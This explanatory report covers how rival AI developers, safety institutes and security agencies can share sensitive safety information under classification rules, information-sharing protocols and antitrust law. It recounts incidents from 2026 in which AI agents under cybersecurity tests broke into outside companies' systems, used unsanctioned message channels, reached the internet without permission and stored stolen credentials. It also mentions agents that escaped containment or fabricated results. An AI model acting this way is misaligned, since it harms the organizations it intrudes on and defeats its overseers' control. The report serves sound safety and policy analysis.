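# Sharing sensitive information and staffing joint AI safety teams across rival companies and government agencies

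## What a joint AI safety team is and why its members withhold information

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and they keep most details of their training methods secret. But their models fail in similar ways, so a danger that one company discovers may well exist in a rival's model too. Government agencies and outside testers have additional relevant information. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend, therefore depends partly on whether these organizations can share what they know.

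A joint AI safety team is a group of people employed by two or more rival firms, agencies or contractors who work on a shared AI safety task. The task might be to trace an incident that crossed several companies' systems, or to find out whether a fault in one firm's model also exists in another's. Each member is still employed by a home organization and will return to it. This tie gives members something to contribute, but it is also the main reason they withhold information.

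### Four kinds of participant

A frontier developer has records of how it trained its models and what they did in private testing. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, the logs of a model's reasoning and actions, for signs that a model had reached the internet during a test. An outsider would have needed the company's consent to run that search. A developer cannot see its rivals' records, so it cannot tell whether an odd result is peculiar to its own model or common across the industry.

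Developers have several reasons to keep such records to themselves, most obviously the fear of losing their lead. In the spring of 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, a data company that serves rival developers, and may have taken details of how those developers train their models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. After this breach, executives will be wary of putting training methods on a shared server.

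Regulators and testing institutes see models from several developers. OpenAI (2026) cites tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic mentions an incident that the same institute reported while testing Claude Mythos 5. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models in partnership with leading developers. Such an institute can notice that two rivals' models fail the same test, but it cannot easily explain why without the training records. It also worries about losing access, because developers who suspect a leak can stop cooperating. Developers worry about who else in government will learn what they share. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for that concern. It reports that after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's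 models, CAISI's director joined talks with the company in June about restoring access to them.

Security agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, hold intelligence about what foreign services and criminals are doing, much of it classified. They may also know how AI models perform against the government's own networks. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him of an authorized test in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. The NSA has issued no statement, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out, so the only evidence available publicly is Warner's account of the conversation. Agencies have reason to stay silent, because a warning can show an adversary which of its operations the agency has been watching or which of the government's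 defences are weak.

Contractors and other outside testers often work with several developers at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents involving AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In these incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, models from several large companies acted against their users' wishes, escaped containment during tests, or fabricated results. No single developer could have compiled that list from its own files. A contractor also knows how it built a test, while the developer may not. But a tester that passed one client's results to a competitor would soon lose its business, and clients are already nervous. Tom's Hardware reported that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used that position to give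 colleagues access to the restricted Mythos model.

### The July 2026 incidents as failures of information

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not yet know which model had powered the attack. The attack came from OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI did not know at the time that its models were responsible.

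OpenAI's August technical report shows fairly exactly who knew what. The models compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alert on July 19 pointed to strange behaviour by models under test, but staff still did not connect it to the break-in. OpenAI's responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the models had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source on July 21.

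Each company had part of the answer, and one conversation was enough to put the parts together. The delay allowed further intrusions. On July 19, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, models under test were breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI stopped the tests only after that day's alert. The FBI had heard of the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

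Rivalry explains only part of this, because much of the missing information was inside OpenAI. A joint team can pass on only what someone at a member organization has noticed and understood. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen a model using an unsanctioned message channel and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring alert followed on June 27, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. In early July, engineers took a compromised internal service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the models' messages to one another meant, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

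OpenAI's announcement immediately prompted a rival, Anthropic, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing partner in whose environment they occurred. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did. Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the three victims on July 27, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR to examine.

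The break-in went unrecognized for about seven months. Anthropic began searching only after a rival's admission, and completed the search only when preparing for an outside review. Anthropic's experience is better evidence for sharing than OpenAI's, because Anthropic only needed to know that such a break-in could happen, and OpenAI could tell it that without revealing anything about its training methods. If OpenAI had sent a warning after the observation in May, Anthropic might have looked two months sooner, although it is far from clear that OpenAI's staff understood enough in May to write one.

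The aftermath helps explain why a company lawyer might counsel silence. On August 3 a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) asked whether a developer might be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking statute, for what an AI agent does on its own. Silence would hardly have protected OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already found the name of its server, and the state officials complained of poor oversight, not of candour. In Anthropic's case the victims had noticed nothing, so a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet for a long time with little risk of discovery.

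Companies that disclose information also choose what to leave out. Fortune (2026) reported that days after OpenAI's admission, AI executives were still pressing the company for details of how the attack had happened. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the August report omitted the instructions researchers had given the models. Anthropic released one transcript and at first withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. That is a respectable reason, but withholding transcripts leaves other developers with less to learn from.

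### Joint teams, exchanges, audits and mergers

People from different organizations worked together in several ways that summer, but most of these groups were not joint teams.

In a standing data exchange, members share reports under a fixed agreement while their staff stay at their own organizations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement of this kind. Another example is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on July 14 to help agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies fix software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an exchange that would connect frontier developers and data center operators with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. It argues that the Forum's efforts lack government participation and sufficient legal protection. An exchange suits facts that members already know how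 to describe. It works less well for a puzzle like the one on July 20, when neither company could tell which of its facts mattered until it heard the other's.

Auditors may work inside a company, but they are not part of a joint team, because they judge the company's work rather than share it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the models had behaved. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts. Their job was to reach an independent view, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, as Forlini notes. Auditors have to keep their distance from the organization they examine, including embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with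 continuing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive promised such evaluators in September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

Merging projects removes the rivalry between them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter that comes close to a merger. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project nears artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Unlike members of a joint team, staff who combined their work on those terms would no longer have a competing project at home to protect.

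Most current AI arrangements are exchanges or audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that six AI companies signed with the White House on September 29. The accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, board oversight and regular meetings on standards. At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The internal team is not a joint team because it has only one employer.

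Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李, says the body is meant to support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Ten AI companies and six states have also signed a declaration in which the companies promise some independent testing and early warnings, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

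A few efforts have come closer to a joint team. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, which resembled a pair of audits. OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face after July 20 and Anthropic's review with Irregular came closer still, because people with different employers worked on the same problem. Both began after the damage was done, and the organizations also ran separate inquiries. Felstead's list of possible collaborations between developers goes further and includes jointly developed safety tests and even jointly built models for safety research. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law deters such work, whether or not the fear is well founded.

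### The case of Firm A and Firm B

In a hypothetical case, Firm A, a frontier developer, finds a flaw in its training process that makes the finished model drop its safeguards when given a certain kind of input, one nobody would type by accident. Its engineers think the models of Firm B, a competitor, probably have the same flaw, because both firms have published descriptions of a similar training stage. They cannot confirm this without Firm B's records. A precise warning to Firm B would reveal unpublished details of Firm A's version of that stage, and any mention of the repair would reveal that Firm A's next model will be late.

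A government agency holds classified intelligence that a foreign service is exploiting flaws of this type, but it does not know what causes them or which companies' models are vulnerable. Staff at a contractor that tests models for both firms have seen Firm B's model misbehave in a way they could not explain. They would recognize Firm A's finding at once, but their contracts forbid them to tell either client about the other. Firm B, which may be in the greatest danger, has one unexplained test result and no particular reason to treat it as urgent.

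Nobody here is breaking a rule. Suppose the two firms, the agency and the contractor each lend one person to a joint team for three months. The agency's analyst knows why the matter is urgent but may not tell colleagues who lack the right clearance. Firm A's engineer can explain the flaw, but one of the listeners will return to work for a competitor. The contractor's tester has the result that would connect the two models, but a confidentiality contract covers it. Once Firm B's engineer understands what the others are discussing, he or she will want to warn Firm B, perhaps before the team has agreed to allow it.

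## Kinds of sensitive information and the handling rules for each

All four members of the hypothetical team would call what they know sensitive, but they would mean different things. A delayed release date and a customer's private conversation are both secret, but leaking them would harm different people, and different people have the right to release them. Five kinds of sensitive information come up regularly in AI safety work, and a team needs to tell them apart before it can decide what to share.

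### Five kinds of sensitive information

Competitively sensitive information includes prices, costs, release dates and product plans, which could help rivals coordinate or gain an unfair advantage. If Firm A tells Firm B that its next model will be late, Firm B may delay its own model or raise its prices. This would harm both companies' customers, so competition law limits what Firm A can disclose, even if Firm A is willing to share more.

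A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Firm A's unpublished version of the training stage is probably one. Disclosure hurts the owner, who may consent to it, usually under a contract that restricts what the recipient does next. Many facts are both trade secrets and competitively sensitive, so people easily confuse the two. But Firm A could license a training method to Firm B, whereas it would be in serious legal trouble if the two firms agreed on release dates.

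Hazardous technical findings are discoveries that would help someone cause harm, such as a working jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). The likely victims are members of the public, and nobody can consent for them. Often no specific law governs whether the discoverer can share these findings, so the discoverer decides, and most restrictions come from voluntary agreements. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, member companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to distribute other material it considers too sensitive to publish.

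Classified information is kept secret under a government's own rules, and only the government can release it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets a US official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. A company's private discovery is therefore not normally classified just because it is dangerous, although separate rules cover nuclear weapons data. A government contractor that produces something it believes should be classified must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials may not classify anything to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

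Personal and customer data include users' conversations with a model and logs that identify businesses whose systems the model interacted with. Disclosure harms the people and businesses in the records, and they, rather than the developer, generally have the right to consent to it. Privacy law and customer contracts also limit what the developer may share.

One document can fall into several of these categories. A customer's conversation with an unreleased model might contain a working jailbreak and also reveal what the next product can do. Anyone who wants to share it must satisfy every rule that applies, since the jailbreak is still dangerous even if the customer gives permission. Splitting the document often helps. The 2009 White House order directs agencies to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum so that the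 rest can circulate. Companies could do the same with trade secrets.

### Who may pass information on, and for what purpose

A security clearance makes a person eligible to receive classified information but does not entitle them to any particular item. Under the 2009 order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that a specific task requires the item. This rule could apply to AI testing under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 White House order that directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. A cleared engineer at Firm A who is repairing a weakness found in this way would need Firm A's results but not Firm B's. The rule works well when somebody can say in advance who needs what, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have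 done in July 2026.

Originator control means that a recipient may pass information on only with the consent of the body that supplied it. For US classified documents created since the 2009 order, this applies only if the originator has marked the material as requiring prior authorization. Otherwise, an agency may give another agency's material to a third without asking, provided the new readers meet the conditions for access. If the NSA sent CAISI a marked report that a foreign service was exploiting a flaw in how companies train their models, CAISI would need the NSA's permission before giving the report to the FBI, even if every reader there had a clearance. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose even marked material to people without clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but must keep the disclosure small and promptly tell the originator.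 A joint team's report might draw on originator-controlled material from four bodies, in which case no one else could read it until all four had consented.

A use restriction limits what a recipient may use information for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the uses the Forum's sharing agreement allows, including testing models, improving safeguards and finding vulnerabilities in a company's own systems. A company that receives a rival's jailbreak may therefore use it to test its own model, but not to criticize the rival's security in a sales presentation.

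Such restrictions are hard to police. The agreement also allows companies to generate training data that closes known safety gaps, and such training can improve a model in other ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers and improves both safety and performance. An outsider examining the finished model could hardly tell whether the company had kept to the permitted purpose.

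Senders use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to tell recipients how widely they may share information. Cybersecurity teams developed the protocol, and their international association, FIRST, maintains the current standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. RED restricts information to the individuals who receive it. AMBER lets them share it with people in their organization and its clients who need it to protect themselves, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within a community, and CLEAR sets no limit. Recipients who want to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the sender.

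The rule about clients could matter a good deal to AI testing contractors. If Firm A sent its contractor an AMBER warning, the contractor could in principle pass it to Firm B, another client. But FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services, and model testing may not count. The contractor's confidentiality agreements would also still apply. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, states that the labels are not legally binding and do not override legal obligations.

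A joint team that borrowed the protocol would need to change some of its defaults. When a speaker gives no label, CISA tells listeners to assume CLEAR, which would be dangerous among competitors. GREEN information can go to the whole cybersecurity community unless the sender names a narrower one. The labels also limit how information is shared but not how it is used, so a firm worried about how a rival will use a warning needs a separate agreement on use. Federal agencies follow the labels on cybersecurity information, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), but the labels do not apply to classified material.

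### When harmless items combine

Two facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. If one of Firm A's engineers mentions that the repair means repeating a training stage, and another says that the stage takes six weeks, Firm B's engineer knows roughly how late Firm A's next model will be. Similarly, a conference speaker might say that Firm A has found a fault in that stage, while the contractor remarks that an unnamed client's model has been behaving oddly. Anyone who knows that Firm B is one of the contractor's clients, and has read Firm B's published account of a similar stage, would then have a fair idea of which product to attack and where to begin.

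The 2009 White House order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and if that connection meets the usual tests for classification. A joint team therefore needs someone to review its combined output, because members who check only their own contributions will miss what the combination reveals. A report that the team writes for an agency might count as information produced for the government, even if companies supplied every fact in it. If the review led the agency to classify the report, Firm A's engineer might lack the clearance to read something he or she had helped write.

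### Sharing, reporting and response

The rules for a message also depend on what prompts it. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, mostly precedes any particular incident, and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set definition. A company notifies a public authority within a fixed period, usually because it is required to, and the information flows one way. Incident response is the real-time effort to contain the damage and recover from it. The affected developer's staff usually lead the response, with help from contractors, lawyers or agencies, and the direction of the information depends on the circumstances.

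By these definitions, Hugging Face's contact with law enforcement in July 2026 was closest to incident reporting, and its conversation with OpenAI on July 20 was part of the response. A warning from OpenAI after its staff's first observation in May would have been information sharing. The Forum argues that such early signs should be shared voluntarily, and that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to a duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. Still, the subpoena that followed OpenAI's admission makes the argument plausible.

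The boundary is harder to draw for Firm A. Firm A knows of no attack, so it would regard a warning to Firm B as ordinary information sharing. But the agency knows that a foreign service is exploiting flaws of this type, and an incident may already have occurred. Firm A might have grounds to file a report but be unable to find out, because the agency's information is classified.

### What safety institutes could share

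Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American government institutes that test AI models should tell an international network of similar bodies. When an item seems useful to share, the institute asks whether it contains sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, as with standards for evaluating models and definitions of an AI incident, the item is a "No Brainer" and the institute shares it by default. If either answer is yes, the item is "High Trust" information, which the institute keeps from the network but might share with a close ally. This category includes model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and test results for unreleased models.

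Everything else goes into a "Gray Area", where the institute decides case by case. Thurnherr includes detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, capability forecasts and test results for models already on the market. All these items have in common is at least one unclear answer, which may become clear once someone specifies how much detail the institute would share and with whom.

Expertise from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, has produced findings that stayed secret, a list of warning signs for one company and a method for the whole industry. In 2024 the NNSA was examining whether Anthropic's Claude models could help people misuse nuclear technology, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The following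 year the NNSA gave Anthropic the list, which distinguishes dangerous conversations from innocent ones and was written at a classification level that the company's staff could receive. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The company could not hand over its users' conversations to check the result, so it tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial ones generated from examples that the NNSA supplied. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

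Removing detail had a drawback. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. The artificial examples had been clearer than what users write, and the company had to review flagged conversations together to recognize the mistakes.

The recipient and the timing also matter. A collection of working jailbreaks would probably count as High Trust information under Thurnherr's questions, but the Forum's members exchange them because each has a model to defend. Test results move from High Trust to the Gray Area when the model is released. If an institute applied the question about capabilities strictly, very little safety research would get a clear no, given the overlap that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and recommends dividing them further. A joint team would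 do best to treat the Gray Area as a list of items that still need sorting into narrower categories.

### Sorting Firm A's report

Suppose Firm A's engineers have written a full internal report on their flaw, including some customer conversations where it appeared. The report contains nothing classified, because Firm A does not know about the foreign service.

| Part of the report | Kind of information | Can Firm A leave it out? |
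|---|---|---|
| New release date and length of the repair | Competitively sensitive | Yes. Firm B does not need it. |
| How the repair works | Trade secret; also hints at the delay | Yes, but Firm B must then devise its own repair. |
| Unpublished details of the training stage | Trade secret | Mostly. Firm A can point to its published description. |
| Customer conversations | Customer data | Yes. Artificial examples can replace them. |
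| The kind of input that triggers the flaw | Hazardous finding | No. Firm B would not know what to test. |

The remaining material consists of a warning, artificial examples and instructions for a test. The warning is that models trained in a way both firms have publicly described may drop their safeguards when given a certain kind of input. This is enough for Firm B to act on. Because the examples are dangerous, Firm A has to control who sees them. It could label the warning AMBER+STRICT, name the engineers at Firm B who may read it, and get a written promise that they will use it only to find and repair the flaw. Under that label, Firm B would need permission to ask the contractor about its own unexplained test result, and Firm A would be wise to give that permission in advance.

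The shortened warning might still mislead Firm B if the flaw depends on an unpublished detail, because Firm B could run the test, find nothing and wrongly conclude that its model is safe. Firm A could reduce that risk by explaining how the triggering inputs vary, but that would reveal more about its training. Firm B's staff may also guess that Firm A has to repair its own model before releasing it, even if the warning never mentions a delay. Firm A could avoid this by waiting to send the warning until its new model is out, but Firm B's users would be at risk in the meantime.

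## What competition law lets rival AI companies tell each other

Firm A can remove the release date from its warning, but its lawyers may still object to engineers from competing firms discussing unreleased models at all. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, lets rivals talk but forbids agreements that restrain competition, and courts may treat some conversations as evidence of such agreements. Most safety warnings fall well outside this prohibition, but an agreement between Firm A and Firm B to postpone their next models may violate it, even if both firms sincerely believe the delay would protect the public.

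### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price-fixing and dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means a court will not consider any justification once the plaintiff proves the agreement. An agreement to restrict output can also be illegal per se, because scarcity raises prices. Courts judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason. They examine the market, the harm to competition and the benefits, and ask whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with fewer restrictions.

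Companies may defend a restraint on competition by arguing that it makes a market work better, but not by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional society had barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The ruling is a serious problem for AI companies that want to agree to slow development, but not for two firms that share details of a jailbreak, since they have not agreed to compete any less.

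Exchanging information can lead to liability in two ways. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, or argue that the exchange itself weakened competition. Courts usually assess the second claim under the rule of reason, considering what the information is about, how recent and specific it is, and how many companies are in the market. Sharing old averages from an industry of 200 firms is fairly safe, but the risk is higher when one of five firms shares its plans for next month. Because there are few frontier AI developers, exchanges between them are more likely to raise concerns.

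Violating competition law can be a crime, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A company lawyer who approves a conversation that may be illegal therefore takes a large risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

### Why a jailbreak differs from a release date

If Firm A sends Firm B a jailbreak, Firm B can fix a vulnerability in its own model. It learns nothing about Firm A's prices or when Firm A will release its next product, so the two firms have as much reason to compete as before. If Firm A instead told Firm B that its next product was delayed, Firm B could compete less hard, even if neither firm had promised anything. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, makes a similar distinction. It compares exchanges about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity work, and places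 discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the limit of what the law allows.

Some information is both relevant to safety and competitively sensitive. For example, a jailbreak that gets an unreleased model to write a working cyberattack also shows how capable that model is. A company could avoid revealing this by demonstrating the jailbreak on a model it has already released, if that model has the same flaw.

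Competition law also complicates joint responses to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Developers could catch such campaigns sooner if they compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and hashed prompts, which are scrambled so that two companies can check for a match without reading them. But if they also agreed to refuse a particular customer, they would risk being accused of a group boycott, especially if the customer turned out to be an innocent start-up. It is safer to share the evidence and let each company decide alone whether to close the account.

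### The EU and the United Kingdom

European Union law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Exchanging information can be enough to count as a concerted practice. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the acting head of the European Commission's competition department made this point about pricing algorithms in March 2026. EU courts also presume that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market has taken them into account. So if someone from Firm A mentions a release date, Firm B's engineer should object at once and tell Firm B's lawyers.

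EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring improvements that benefit consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. This gives companies somewhat more room to justify an agreement on safety grounds than the 1978 American decision does, but they must assess the agreement themselves and prove that it qualifies if anyone challenges it. UK law is similar in structure. Mayer Brown also reports that the UK Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into large hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. The investigation shows that companies cannot escape the rules by sending commercial data through a third party, though it probably has little bearing on jailbreaks.

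All the large US developers sell in Europe. An American exemption would not protect them there.

### Clean teams

A clean team is a small group that sees a rival's data and keeps it from the rest of the company. Companies planning a merger often use one because they need to examine each other's prices and customers before the deal closes, but are still competitors and will remain so if it falls through. The team is made up of outside consultants, or employees who have no part in pricing, sales or product planning. It analyses the data and reports general conclusions to management, after a lawyer has checked that the report does not reveal the underlying figures. If the merger fails, employees on the team often have to stay out of commercial roles for some months.

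Firm A and Firm B could do the same with their training records. A clean team would compare the records and tell Firm B only that its model probably has the flaw and how to test for it. Neither firm's management would see the other's methods or learn how long the repair would take.

Clean teams are harder to staff for AI safety work than for mergers. A merging company can usually spare an accountant from its pricing department for six months. But the engineers who can recognize a flaw in a training process are often the ones who design the next process, and they will remember a rival's method long after a price list would have gone out of date. A developer may therefore be unable to form a clean team that both understands the problem and can be kept away from product development.

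Outside testers are an attractive alternative because they already see several companies' models, but they would still need rules about what information they can pass on. Mayer Brown describes two recent US appeals court decisions on pricing software in which liability depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A contractor that compared Firm A's unpublished results with Firm B's would also be pooling such information. The legal risk would be much lower because the information would concern flaws rather than prices, but a careless report could still reveal to each client how advanced the other's next model is.

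### American guidance from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. According to the Mondaq analysis, the statement covered technical material such as defensive measures and the signatures of known attacks, but not prices, customers or strategic plans.

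The statement described only what two federal agencies were likely to do. In December 2015 Congress went further and passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain cybersecurity information or help one another for a cybersecurity purpose. Schnabel and Crane, in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, accept that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but they think it mattered because it made the law clear.

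It is less clear whether the 2015 Act is still in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November until January 30, 2026. In July 2026 Senator Schiff's office wrote that current law permits sharing information about cyber threats, which suggests that Congress extended it again. The extensions have been short, so a company that wants to rely on the Act in December 2026 should first check that it is still in force.

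Even if it were in force, the Act would cover only part of what a joint AI safety team needs to share. Stolen credentials are ordinary cybersecurity data whether a person or a model stole them, so the Act would probably have covered much of what OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other on July 20. But Schnabel and Crane think it does not cover risks like the one Firm A discovered, that a training stage can make a model drop its safeguards, and Senator Schiff's office agrees.

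In 2000, the agencies also published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, at the end of the Biden administration. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, blamed the withdrawal on spite. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and accepted comments until May. Several organizations, including the research institute RAND, asked for guidance on AI. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts about it.

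In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Neither agency appears to have published any by early December. In the Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), dated November 17, the Chamber's experts were still hoping for guidance.

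### The July 2026 bill, clause by clause

On July 23 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two from each party, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt cooperation on six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation, weaponization or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
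- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
- a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
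- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

The list is broad but omits much of AI safety. It would not protect two developers who discussed why their models encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves. Firm A's flaw would probably qualify, because a model that drops its safeguards might become harder to control or help someone build a weapon. Unauthorized access that benefits a listed country may be the clearest ground for protection, but in the hypothetical case only the agency knows about the foreign service, and it cannot tell Firm A.

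The bill's exemption covers two activities. The first is exchanging information or "assistance" in good faith to deal with one of the six risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so Firm A could lend an engineer to a joint team as well as send a warning. Lending staff to a rival raises other problems that antitrust protection would not solve. The second activity is agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce one of the risks.

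Both parts require an exclusive purpose, which the bill defines as one where no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves anything else. This test could be hard to apply because many safety techniques also make a model more useful. If a training method that Firm B's engineer learned on the joint team made Firm B's model both safer and more useful, a judge would have to decide how substantial the added usefulness was, and whether it was a purpose or only a side effect.

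A company that receives information must use it only for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A clean team would be one such control. The exemption is also an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. It might win only after two years of expensive litigation. A careful company would therefore record the reason for each conversation, which could slow the quick exchanges that the bill's supporters want.

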